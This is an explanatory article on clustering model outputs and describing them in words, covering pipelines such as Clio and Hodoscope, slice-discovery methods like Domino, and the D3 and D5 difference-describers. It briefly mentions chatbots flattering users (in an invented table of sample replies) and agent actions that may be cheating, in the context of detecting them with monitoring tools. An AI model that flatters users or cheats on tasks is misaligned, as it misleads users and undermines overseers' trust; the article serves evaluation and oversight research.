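# Unsupervised Clustering and Description of AI Model Behavior

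## What it means to cluster and describe a model's behavior

Unsupervised clustering and description is a way of finding out what an AI model does without deciding beforehand what to look for. A researcher gathers many of the model's outputs, an algorithm sorts them into groups of similar items, called clusters, and a language model reads some items from each cluster and describes what they have in common. "Unsupervised" means that nobody has labeled the outputs in advance. Developers also use the method to compare two models, or two versions of one model, and to find the kinds of input on which a model does badly.

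Evaluators usually study a model by writing a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule, running the model, and reporting the score. This works for behavior that the evaluator had in mind. A set of arithmetic problems will show whether a new version calculates better than the old one, but not that it has started to flatter its users. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) gives this limitation as the reason to look for differences between models automatically. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), which describes Anthropic's system for studying conversations with its Claude models, says that tests before release "can only test for issues we think to look for". Even when a score changes, the developer may learn little from it. In an example from *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026), a model's accuracy drops from 75% to 72%, which shows the developer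 that something has changed but not what, why, or how to fix it.

The model writes far too much for anyone to read it all. Tamkin and colleagues estimate the traffic at millions of messages a day. Someone who read one conversation a minute, eight hours every working day, would need about eight years to read the one million conversations in the study's main sample.

Most researchers in this area automate the reading with a pipeline. They collect outputs, often summarize each one, turn the texts into numbers, cluster the numbers, have a language model describe the clusters, check the descriptions on fresh data, and give the result to a person. In *Calliope*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) call the middle of this procedure a "lossy pipeline", which seems fair because every step can introduce errors that later steps rarely correct.

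### Collecting and summarizing

Clustering can find a behavior only if some prompt in the dataset elicits it. Kempf and colleagues ran pairs of models on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations with chatbots, and they warn that such general prompts may miss differences confined to one specialist field. A method tuned on one dataset may also work less well on another. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot program in which three outside research groups tested their questions on WildChat before Anthropic applied them to Claude conversations. WildChat leans toward casual and creative use, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations.

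Those questions are asked in the summarizing step, where a language model reads each conversation and answers something like "what task is the user working on?" Only the answer is passed to the next step. The model can misread slang, miss sarcasm or invent details. A worse problem arises when the question assumes something that the conversation may not contain. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of asking for every user's attitude toward running. Claude would supply one for everybody, so a person asking for book recommendations might be recorded as disliking exercise. Similarly, a model asked to name a problem in each conversation will name one even when there is none. A simple remedy is to allow "nothing notable" as an answer.

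### Embedding

An algorithm cannot measure the distance between two texts directly, so a neural network first converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that similar texts get similar lists. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), a tool for reviewing the actions of AI agents, uses embeddings of 3,072 numbers.

But similar in what respect? Take eight invented replies from a chatbot, four about medicine and four about money.

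| No. | Reply | Cluster from the raw text | Summary of what the reply does | Cluster from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I can't advise on ibuprofen doses. | Medicine | Declines to answer | Refusing |
| 2 | What a sharp question about ibuprofen! | Medicine | Praises the user | Flattering |
| 3 | Ibuprofen might help, or it might not. | Medicine | Avoids committing itself | Hedging |
| 4 | I'm unable to discuss ibuprofen with wine. | Medicine | Declines to answer | Refusing |
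| 5 | Your savings plan is brilliant. | Money | Praises the user | Flattering |
| 6 | Bonds could be safer, but it's hard to say. | Money | Avoids committing itself | Hedging |
| 7 | I can't tell you which fund to buy. | Money | Declines to answer | Refusing |
| 8 | Paying off the mortgage early? How wise! | Money | Praises the user | Flattering |

Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, one for topic (0 for medicine, 5 for money) and one for manner (0 for refusing, 1 for hedging, 2 for flattering). Reply 1, a refusal about ibuprofen, is at (0, 0); reply 2, flattery about ibuprofen, is at (0, 2); and reply 7, a refusal about funds, is at (5, 0). Reply 1 is 2 units from reply 2 and 5 units from reply 7, so the raw texts group by topic. Summarizing removes the topic number. Replies 1, 4 and 7, all refusals, are now at the same point, and the clusters are refusing, flattering and hedging.

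Real embeddings have no such tidy axes, but they do tend to group texts by topic. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, clustered 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings gave one cluster about time and distance, one about money and one about counting objects. The researchers then told an embedding model that accepts instructions to group the solutions by style of reasoning, and got much the same three subjects. They got clusters of style, such as solutions built on "first" and "then" or on "so" and "since", by using only the reasoning-related features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as many features, few of them active at once. When they searched for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the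 autoencoder's features returned a text that was itself looping. Clusters can also form around something even shallower than topic. In *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025), a project on health care policy, they formed around keywords and names instead of arguments.

Summarizing first helps, though how much depends on the data. When Zhong and colleagues dropped the summaries from their tool, the first confirmed case of misbehavior fell from about 3rd to about 31st place in the reviewer's list on one test set, but by only a few places on two others. A drawback is that whoever writes the summarizing instruction decides which similarities count. For example, the summaries in the table above omit medicine, so an analyst working from them alone could not notice that the chatbot refuses mostly when the question is medical.

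### Clustering

K-means is the simplest common algorithm for the next step. The analyst picks a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* center points among the embeddings, often at random. It assigns every item to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its items, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between items and their centers. The analyst can't choose *k* by minimizing that total, because a larger *k* can always shrink it further, until every item has its own cluster and the total is zero. The choice of *k* sets how fine-grained the clusters are and can determine what the analyst finds, as in a dispute over AI metaphors about time discussed later.

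K-means also assigns every item to exactly one cluster, even if the item fits none of them or fits several. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on its Claude.ai service span several topics. It warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, that differently worded summaries may spread one behavior over several clusters, and that a small cluster may combine several behaviors. It therefore advises against reading much into differences in cluster size.

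HDBSCAN, a density-based method, looks for regions where items lie close together with emptier space around them, and keeps those that persist as it tightens the standard for "close". The analyst sets a minimum cluster size instead of a number of clusters, and items in the empty space are labeled "noise". This avoids forcing misfits into clusters, but it can leave a large share of the items unclustered. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), where the items were records of a model's internal activity, HDBSCAN labeled 77.1% of them as noise, and the main analysis used k-means with 12 clusters. The minimum size is no easier to choose than *k*. When Zhong and colleagues compared HDBSCAN with their own method, the best minimum size was 128 on one test set, 256 on another and 2 on the last, and they could identify those values only because they already knew the correct answers.

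Both approaches struggle with rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous in a single conversation, k-means will group that conversation with more common ones, and HDBSCAN will label it noise. Tamkin and colleagues say that their system is not useful for finding such cases and cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

Standard quality scores are also not enough to determine whether a grouping is good. The silhouette score compares an item's average distance to its own cluster, *a*, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, *b*, and equals (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. With the invented numbers above, reply 1 scores 0.81 when the clusters are topics and 0.18 when they are behaviors, even though the analyst wanted behaviors. Cohen and colleagues point out that a score computed from the same embeddings as the clusters tends to look favorable whether or not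 the clusters are useful. They add a more direct test, in which a language model or a person sees five conversations from one cluster and one from outside it and picks the odd one out.

Their own system does not use embeddings. A language model extracts keywords from each document, proposes topics from the most common keywords, and assigns each document to a topic. On one large dataset, this cost about $175, compared with $40 for an embedding-based system.

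### Describing

The describer, the language model that names a cluster, normally works from only a sample of the cluster. In *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a marketing study, GPT-4o-mini wrote each label from the three documents nearest the cluster's center. Such a label may fit documents near the center better than those near the edges. To test descriptions, Cohen and colleagues show a judge several of them along with conversations from one cluster, and ask which description matches the conversations.

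Descriptions can also be harsher than the material they summarize. According to Anthropic, ordinary agreement with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". This happens partly because the prompt asks Claude to be frank about harm, and partly because Claude itself readily names issues. Anthropic's manual check found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description, but it covered only descriptions of topic. Nobody has shown that the figure holds for descriptions of behavior, which leave more room for judgment and may partly reflect the describer's own expectations. As a precaution, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* refers to clusters by number in its statistics and attaches descriptions only afterwards.

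### Proposing and confirming

A description at this stage is a hypothesis. It needs checking on other data, because the describer based it on whatever was striking in the sample it read, and it will naturally fit that sample. Kempf and colleagues generated hypotheses from their 1,000 prompts and tested them on 500 held-out prompts, which the describer had never seen. They report two easily confused figures. The acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that a judge upholds on the original data, so it only shows whether the describer read that data properly. Accuracy is how often a hypothesis points to the right model in the held-out cases where the behavior appears.

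Some methods separate the two jobs less completely. VisDiff, Dunlap's method for describing differences between two sets of images, has a proposer that generates differences from captions of randomly sampled images and a ranker that scores each difference on all the images. Scoring on all the images guards against an unlucky sample, but they include the ones that suggested the difference.

The eight replies show why a pattern in the original data is not enough: it may be due to chance. The chatbot refused two of the four medical questions and one of the four about money, so a describer could truthfully write that it refused medical questions twice as often. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if only chance were at work, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence against chance. Here, if three refusals fell at random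 among the eight replies, two or more would land on the medical ones half the time, so the p-value is 0.5 and the finding is not yet evidence of a real difference. Cohen and colleagues used the 0.05 threshold when human raters compared the output of two systems side by side. They set aside the ties and calculated how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. The threshold limits false positives only for a single test. If researchers test forty hypotheses with no real effect behind them, about two will yield values below 0.05 by luck, so they use methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

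A person still needs to check results that have been tested on held-out data. The judge is usually another language model and can be wrong, so Kempf and colleagues consider manual verification essential for any hypothesis with serious consequences. They also note that their tests check only the differences a method has proposed and cannot reveal the ones it missed. A person must also decide whether a confirmed pattern is bad. Zhong and colleagues deliberately leave this judgment out of their tool, since an unusual action may be cheating or just a different way of working. Review is weakest when privacy rules keep the reviewer from reading the raw text. In the outside studies of Claude conversations, nobody could read the conversations, and Anthropic acknowledges that this made badly worded questions hard to catch.

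### Three tasks

Dunlap separates three questions that researchers use this pipeline to answer: what users expect of a model, what the model gets wrong, and how models compare. Each question calls for different data and a different standard of success.

Describing a single collection requires only the data in that collection. Any recurring pattern counts, and the result is good if the clusters cover most of the material and their names describe them accurately.

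Contrasting two collections requires the same kind of material from both, ideally replies to the same prompts, and a pattern matters only if it is more frequent in one collection than in the other. "Helps with programming" may be the largest cluster for each of two models without showing how they differ. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare collections without clustering. They measure how often each feature occurs in each collection, subtract, and look at the largest differences. This produces a behavioral diff, a written list of what one model does more than the other.

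Neither a description nor a diff shows whether a behavior is wrong. Finding that a model refuses to give a drug dose in three of eight replies is a description, and finding that a rival model refuses in only one is a diff, but the developer may have intended those refusals. To find where a model fails, researchers must first mark each item right or wrong. They can then search for a slice, which is a coherent subset of inputs on which the model does worse than it does overall. The subset must be coherent because grouping a model's errors together always gives 0% accuracy and teaches researchers nothing. Image classifiers are the easiest place to start because their test images already come with the correct answers.

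## Domino and the search for hidden error groups in image classifiers

Before language models could describe clusters in words, researchers were already searching for groups of images on which a classifier does badly, a task called slice discovery. The usual example comes from chest X-rays. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known model for detecting a collapsed lung that did substantially worse on patients without a chest drain. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a drain, so a model can score well by recognizing the drain instead of the lung, but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The labels recorded only whether the lung had collapsed, so the overall score did not reveal the problem.

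### Defining a slice

A slice has to meet two conditions. The first concerns loss, a number for how wrong the model's answer is on one item. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, state it like this, where ε is a margin that the analyst chooses:

average loss in the slice > average loss on all the data + ε

If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the average loss is the error rate. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of all X-rays and on 35% of those without a drain. The X-rays without a drain then meet the condition for any margin below 25 percentage points.

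The second condition is coherence, which means the members must share something a person could recognize and name. High loss alone is not enough. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) looked at the highest-loss items in a set of product reviews and found mostly labeling mistakes, such as a four- or five-star rating on a review whose text said one star was too high. Researchers have no agreed formula for coherence, and the methods below differ mainly in how they try to achieve it.

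### GEORGE and Spotlight

GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, clusters images before looking at errors. It clusters the classifier's internal representations of the images separately for each class, so that a hidden subclass such as "no drain" might form its own cluster. K-means often missed small clusters, which tend to be the rare and badly handled ones, so GEORGE makes more clusters than it needs and filters out the spurious ones. It then retrains the classifier to do better on its worst cluster. This cut the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average over four datasets, compared with 51% for a method that had the true subclass labels.

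Spotlight searches directly for errors and ignores the rest of the data. It places a sphere among the classifier's internal representations and weights each item by its position, from 1 at the center to 0 beyond the edge. It then moves and resizes the sphere to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. The total weight must stay above a minimum, or the sphere would shrink onto the single worst item. On a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces, Spotlight found faces in profile, young children and faces in shadow. d'Eon and colleagues also compared the images in GEORGE's worst clusters on the same photographs, and judged that they had little in common beyond their label.

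### How Domino works

Neither method produces a description of the groups it finds, so a person has to look at the images and guess what they have in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first slice discovery method that also produces a description. The method has three steps.

The first step is to embed the images with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions to give an image and a fitting caption similar embeddings, such as a photograph of a snowy road and the words "a snowy road". This makes images more likely to group by things people have words for, and it makes the third step possible. For X-rays and recordings of brain activity, the researchers used similar networks trained on scans or recordings paired with written reports.

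The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups and gives each item a probability of belonging to each one. An ordinary mixture model would use only the embeddings. Domino's also uses the correct label and the classifier's prediction. For each slice it estimates how large the slice is, where its embeddings lie, how often each label occurs in it and how often the classifier makes each prediction. It scores the fit between an image and a slice by multiplying four terms:

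P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ

Domino sums these products over all slices to get the probability of the image. It then alternates between assigning images to slices and re-estimating the slices, which makes the whole dataset increasingly probable under the model.

The exponent γ sets how much errors matter compared with appearance. Suppose the classifier mistakes a photograph of an empty sky for a bird. Two equally large slices both contain empty skies and fit the photograph's embedding equally well, but the classifier answers "bird" for 80% of the first slice and 10% of the second. At γ = 0, the photograph is equally likely to belong to either slice. At γ = 1, it is 8 times as likely to belong to the first, and at γ = 10, the default, about a billion times as likely. So Domino tends to separate the skies that the classifier gets wrong from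 those it gets right, even when they look alike. This helps find errors, but it also causes a problem that a later user study found.

In the third step, Domino describes each slice with a phrase from a list of thousands of candidates. It subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class from the slice's average embedding, then picks the phrase that best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the best match would usually be the name of the class. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for "car" and one for "night". The average image in the slice is at (5, 4), and the average car is at (5, 1). Domino scores a phrase by multiplying its numbers pairwise with the slice's and adding the results. Without the subtraction, "car" at (1, 0) scores 5 and "night" at (0, 1) scores 4, so Domino would pick "car". Subtracting the average car leaves (0, 3), so "night" scores 3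 and "car" scores 0. Domino can only pick phrases from the list, so if none is suitable, it will return an unsuitable one.

### Testing on artificial slices

Because the weaknesses of real classifiers are not known in advance, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known weaknesses. They used labeled photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, and introduced three common causes of failure. In some cases, they made a subclass rare, at 1% to 10% of its class. In others, they made the label correlate with another feature, as collapsed lungs correlate with chest drains, or mislabeled a subclass more often than the rest. They trained a classifier on each altered dataset and kept the cases in which its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the chosen slice, or group of examples, than elsewhere.

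A trained classifier may also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that found one would appear to have failed. The researchers therefore added cases with simulated predictions, where they distributed all the other errors at random. They scored each method by precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered slice that belong to the planted slice.

Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's exact name or a synonym in 35% of cases with rare slices, 41% with correlations and 39% with wrong labels. The right name was among the top ten phrases in about half of cases. These were the best results of 2022, but Domino still missed most of the slices, and the researchers warned that such a tool could give users a false sense of security.

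The tests also compared Domino's embeddings and mixture model with alternatives. For classifiers trained on photographs, CLIP embeddings did no better than those of a good image-only network, but both beat the classifier's own representations, which GEORGE and Spotlight use, by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a correlated feature, presumably because the feature then shows up in its representations. On rare and wrongly labeled slices of photographs, Domino's mixture model had about twice the precision of the next best method. On correlation slices, however, it did worse than a naive baseline that grouped the images by correct label and prediction without further clustering.

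### What people concluded from the slices

A planted slice has a known name, but a developer who uses Domino on a real model gets a set of images and has to work out what they mean. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such sets. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and planted no errors in it. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they produced four slices with Domino, four with PlaneSpot (a similar method that uses the model's own representations and its confidence), and four by picking misclassified images at random, for a total of 60.

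Fifteen computer science students with some machine learning experience each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they looked at the top 20 images, with the model's errors marked, and described one group of images on which the model seemed to do badly. They also selected the images that fit the description and rated how hard it was to write. Three students described each slice, giving 180 hypotheses in total.

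To check a hypothesis, the researchers had CLIP rank other photographs of the same object by their similarity to the description, then picked out by hand up to 40 that matched. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was more than 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the object. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

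Only 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. These shares also depended on how the researchers checked for correctness. CLIP tends to return clear, unobstructed views, which are easier for the model. For example, the model found the broccoli in 88% of CLIP's typical broccoli photographs but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The main analysis therefore compares one CLIP sample with another. The researchers also tried comparing the matching photographs with every photograph of the object, and then tried another search method, which returned harder images.

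| How the researchers checked the hypotheses | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches against typical photographs (main analysis) | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Matches against all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Different search, against all photographs of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The order of the methods stays the same, so Domino does seem to help. How often a hypothesis is true is much less certain.

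More surprisingly, the number of images that fit a participant's hypothesis barely predicted whether it was correct. Among hypotheses that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses. Earlier researchers had treated a slice as good if it was coherent, meaning that most of its images fit one description. Participants found that more images fit their descriptions with Domino and PlaneSpot (about 13 of 20) than with random errors (about 9), and they found these slices easier to describe.

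A model can fail on a slice and still do well on images that fit the slice's description. Suppose 200 of the giraffe photographs also contain zebras, and the model finds the giraffe in 166 of them, or 83%, which is also its accuracy on giraffes in general. A method that looks for errors can put 15 of the 34 misses and 5 successes at the top of a slice, where the accuracy is then 25%. All 20 photographs contain zebras, so "giraffes with zebras" describes the slice perfectly, even though zebras don't affect the model's accuracy. Johnson and colleagues offer this kind of selection as a hypothesis and did not test it separately, but it follows naturally from how the methods work. Domino's second step, with its high γ, is designed to separate errors from similar images that the model got right.

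People also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and three different descriptions for 30%. In one slice that everyone described the same way, the model had missed broccoli on pizza.

### More coherent slices

Newer methods have improved on Domino's scores. Yu and colleagues measure a slice's coherence by linking each image to its nearest neighbors among the CLIP embeddings and counting how many of those neighbors are in the slice. If the average member has 8 of its 10 nearest neighbors in the slice, the slice's "manifold compactness" is 8. Their algorithm then chooses the images that maximize the total loss plus a multiple of the number of links among them, up to a maximum slice size. They ran it on 886 public test cases of the kind Eyuboglu and colleagues devised. The table shows the precision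 at 10.

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Wrongly labeled slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

On a classifier that recognizes blond hair, the algorithm found a slice of blond men. The classifier was right about 33.8% of the images in that slice, compared with 76.4% of the images of all blond people. On a detector for driving scenes, the algorithm found pedestrians and traffic lights at night. Both results are plausible, but a tighter slice still has the giraffe problem, because the algorithm gains by including blond men whom the classifier got wrong and leaving out those it got right. The 33.8% figure is therefore probably too low for blond men in general, and finding the true figure would require testing the classifier on all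 of them.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) instead object in *CB-SLICE* that Domino's description comes from CLIP, which had no part in the classifier's decision, so it may miss the real cause of the error or bring in CLIP's own biases. They use concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts, such as a bird's size or the color of its wings, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The researchers can switch a concept on or off and see how much the answer changes. They keep the concepts that matter most for the errors, cluster the misclassified images by the model's predictions of those concepts, and name each cluster after the concepts that most determine which images belong to it.

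On four datasets with known weaknesses, this method reached a precision at 10 of 0.83 to 1.0 when the researchers trained both stages of the model together. Domino reached 0.41 to 0.86 on the same models. Spotlight never got above 0.13, far below its results in the table, which suggests that these scores depend a lot on the choice of test.

The explanations can be more specific than a description of what the images show. One dataset pairs land birds with land backgrounds and water birds with water. The model still classifies about 80% of land birds in front of water correctly, so a mismatched background does not fully explain its errors. In one cluster of failures, the model had wrongly predicted that the bird was of medium size, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. In a task that involves adding two handwritten digits, the method also found that the model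 often read a 3 on the right as a 2, a weakness nobody had planted. However, someone has to supply the concepts and train a special kind of model on them. If the cause of an error is not among those concepts, the method will give the wrong explanation or none, much as with Domino's list of phrases. Every image in these clusters is an error, so the clusters alone cannot show how often the model classifies similar images correctly.

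### Starting from the description

One way to avoid judging a whole group by a selected sample is to find the whole group. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that does this for text. The user supplies a criterion, such as "Muslim", and a language model checks every item in the dataset against it. The model can include a comment about Saudi Arabia that a search for the words "muslim" and "islam" would miss. The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 groups whose members they already knew. Classifiers did significantly worse than average on 7 of these groups, and SemSlicer identified all 7, with one false alarm.

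It did so even though its labels were often wrong, and for a few groups mostly wrong. Some of the apparent mistakes were gaps in the human labels. The researchers looked at 40 comments that SemSlicer seemed to have included wrongly and judged that 24 did belong. Labeling 6,000 comments for one criterion cost about $1.70, against an estimated $432 for human workers. But the user has to think of the criterion, and their first attempt may not match what they want. One researcher who asked for texts about gender got many that merely contained words like "she", then realized they wanted texts about unequal power.

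Sobhani, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can Categorize System Inputs for Performance Analysis*, have a language model generate the criteria as well. It proposes categories from batches of inputs, and a second step discards any that are too vague for a language model to apply with confidence. A language model then classifies every input as inside or outside each remaining category, and the researchers measure how well the system under study performs on the inputs in each one. In one run on 1,000 inputs, the model proposed 128 categories, of which 67 passed the vagueness test. Only 7 were left after the researchers removed near-duplicates and categories with ordinary scores. *GH-ESD* (2025) takes a similar approach to images, with a language model proposing kinds of failure and a second model that can see the images checking them.

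Sobhani and colleagues used their method on 770 comparisons in which people had chosen between answers from Llama 3-70B and Claude 3 Opus. They generated categories from 30% of the data and scored them on the rest. People preferred Llama 52% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time when the request was to make a text more professional. Of the five categories tested, only that one passed a significance threshold tightened to account for multiple tests. Llama's 60% preference rate on psychology questions did not pass.

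A second result looks weaker. On a set of programming problems, GPT-4o solved 60% and CodeLlama-70B 49%, but on problems about network operations CodeLlama led by 38.98% to 37.29%. Those percentages fit 23 and 22 solutions out of 59 problems, so the lead may amount to a single problem. There is firmer evidence that GPT-4o did much worse on network operations than on programming in general. Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the scores are now useful mainly as a test of the method.

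Sobhani and colleagues acknowledge that the categories depend on which model proposes them and can change from one run to the next. They argue that clustering would not have found these categories. When they grouped the requests with k-means, they saw no pattern in the first cluster, which included questions about quantum entanglement, capybaras and a video game character. But all the questions they print from that cluster are short requests for a fact, so the cluster may have had a pattern in the form of the questions rather than their subject.

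## D3 and D5: describing in words how two collections of text differ

Once researchers have marked a model's answers right or wrong, they have two collections of text, and they look for a slice by asking how the two differ. They ask the same question when they compare the replies of two models, or one cluster with everything outside it. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduced D3, a system that describes the difference in a phrase such as "is about sports". Ruiqi Zhong led the work on both D3 and its 2023 successor, D5. The Hodoscope tool is by a different Zhong.

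### How D3 works

D3 uses a describer to propose hypotheses from a few texts and a judge to check them on many more. The describer was GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. It could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), so D3 showed it five texts from each collection and had it complete the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1 ...".

Five random texts may not show the difference, especially if the collections overlap. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier to predict which collection a text came from, and took many of the examples from the texts it classified with the most confidence. They repeated this with different texts until they had 60 hypotheses.

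The judge was UnifiedQA, a smaller model built to answer questions. D3 gave it one text from each collection and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?", then repeated the question with the texts swapped. A hypothesis scored 1 on the pair if the judge answered yes only when sentence A came from the collection the hypothesis described, 0 if it answered yes only in the other order, and 0.5 if it gave the same answer twice. A judge that always answered yes would therefore give every hypothesis 0.5, the same as guessing. D3 averaged the scores over 400 random pairs and returned the five best hypotheses.

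Neither model had been trained for its job, and no suitable training data existed. The researchers put together 302 hypotheses with GPT-3's help, had GPT-3 write texts to fit each one, and paid people to remove the texts that didn't fit. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to work out a hypothesis from five texts that fit it and five that didn't, and fine-tuned the judge to recognize which of two texts fit a hypothesis better.

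### The 54-task benchmark

The researchers tested D3 on 54 existing text classification tasks, such as distinguishing messages for feminism from messages against it. Each task came with at least one human description of the difference. The researchers compared these descriptions with D3's five best hypotheses, without knowing which version of the system had produced the hypotheses, and counted only the closest match.

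| Version of D3 | Same meaning | Close | Correlated only | Unrelated | Same or close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no fine-tuning or judge | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 7% |
| Smaller GPT-3, no fine-tuning, with judge | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 31% |
| Smaller GPT-3, fine-tuned, with judge | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 61% |
| Larger GPT-3, fine-tuned, with judge | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 76% |

Checking the hypotheses on more data raised the score from 7% to 31% without changing the describer. Fine-tuning the describer raised it to 61%, and using a larger describer raised it to 76%. The researchers did not systematically test whether the judge was still useful after fine-tuning. They ruled out simple memorization, since a version that could only choose among the training hypotheses reached 19%. The 76% counts the best of five answers, while the top-ranked answer alone was the same as the correct answer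 or close to it in 59% of tasks.

In another respect the score is too harsh, because it assumes that the human descriptions are right. One dataset supposedly contrasts subjective with objective sentences, and several research groups had used it that way. D3 described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films. Both answers count as "unrelated" and make up two of the best version's six failures, but the researchers checked the paper that introduced the dataset and found that its sentences did come from those sources. Another of the six was a real failure, in which D3 said that questions asking about an entity contain a word that rhymes with "tree".

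D3's descriptions could also predict how a model would behave. On a dataset of text messages, D3 reported that spam contained more hyperlinks. The researchers then gave a classifier trained on that dataset ten of their own work messages that contained links. It labeled all ten as spam, but none of them after the researchers removed the links.

### Validity in D5

D3's judge compares texts in pairs. D5, which Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, instead checks each text separately, so a hypothesis must be something that can be true or false of a single text, like "mentions feelings of paranoia". The validity of a hypothesis *h* is the difference in how often it holds in collections A and B:

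V(h) = average of T(h, x) over the texts x in A − average of T(h, x) over the texts x in B

T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that *h* is true of text *x*. Three paid raters each answer on a scale from "certainly no" (0) to "certainly yes" (1), and T is the average of their answers.

Suppose A contains four replies from one chatbot, B contains four from another, and the hypothesis is "offers further help". If the replies in A score 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.25, their average is 0.75. If those in B score 1, 0, 0 and 0, their average is 0.25, so V is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. V is 1 if every text in A scores 1 and every text in B scores 0. It is 0 if the two averages are equal, and negative if the average for B is higher.

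Human ratings are expensive, so D5 estimates V with a FLAN-T5 language model fine-tuned on about 3,100 human ratings. The estimate, V′, uses the same formula as V but replaces the raters' judgments with the model's.

### Giving the describer a goal

Two collections usually differ in many ways, most of which don't interest the user. If the collections are news from 2007 and news from 2008, the description "contains news from 2008" correctly separates them but is useless to someone who wants to know how the topics changed. D5 therefore gives the describer a few sentences on where the texts came from and what the user wants to learn. Older methods that look for words that distinguish the collections can't use such a goal. When one of them was used to find how English and German texts differed in topic, it returned common words like "the" and "die".

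As in D3, the describer (a later version of GPT-3) proposes 60 hypotheses, but it now receives up to 25 texts from each collection. D5 selects these texts so that no single word is much more common on one side, which discourages hypotheses about individual words. D5 also rewrites comparisons such as "is more likely to include slang" as statements about one text, such as "includes slang". The judge then checks each hypothesis on both collections. D5 discards any hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001 and returns the rest as discoveries. It then repeats the process to find what is more common in B.

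To see whether the goal helped, three of the researchers rated 400 hypotheses for relevance on a scale from 0 to 2, without knowing which came from a describer that had seen the goal. The average was 1.68 with the goal and 1.20 without it. Ratings of novelty and significance were also higher with the goal. Paid outside raters saw a much smaller difference in relevance, 1.56 against 1.44, and their ratings hardly correlated with the researchers'.

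### SYND5 and OPEND5

The 300 artificial problems in SYND5 test the use of a goal more directly because their answers are known. GPT-4 and Claude wrote the texts on request, such as a rap in French about a sports team recruiting athletes. In each problem, the collections differ in the way the goal asks about and also in an irrelevant way, called the distractor. If the goal is to find a difference in topic, the first collection might be largely about sports and entirely in English, and the second largely about art and entirely in French.

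Choosing the description with the highest validity (V) can give the wrong answer here. If six of ten English texts are about sports and none of the French ones are, the right answer, "is about sports", has a V of 0.6, but the distractor, "is in English", has a V of 1.

With GPT-4 as the describer, D5 found the right difference in 23% of problems. This fell to 9% without the goal, 6% without the checking step and 2% without either. When near matches counted as correct, the full system scored 53%, but the version without the goal still scored 43%. On a similar test built from *New York Times* articles, the older GPT-3.5 found the right difference 61% of the time with both the goal and the checking step, and 10% with neither. The goal and the checking step clearly help, but the absolute scores depend heavily on the texts and on what counts as a match, and they come from models that developers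 have long since replaced.

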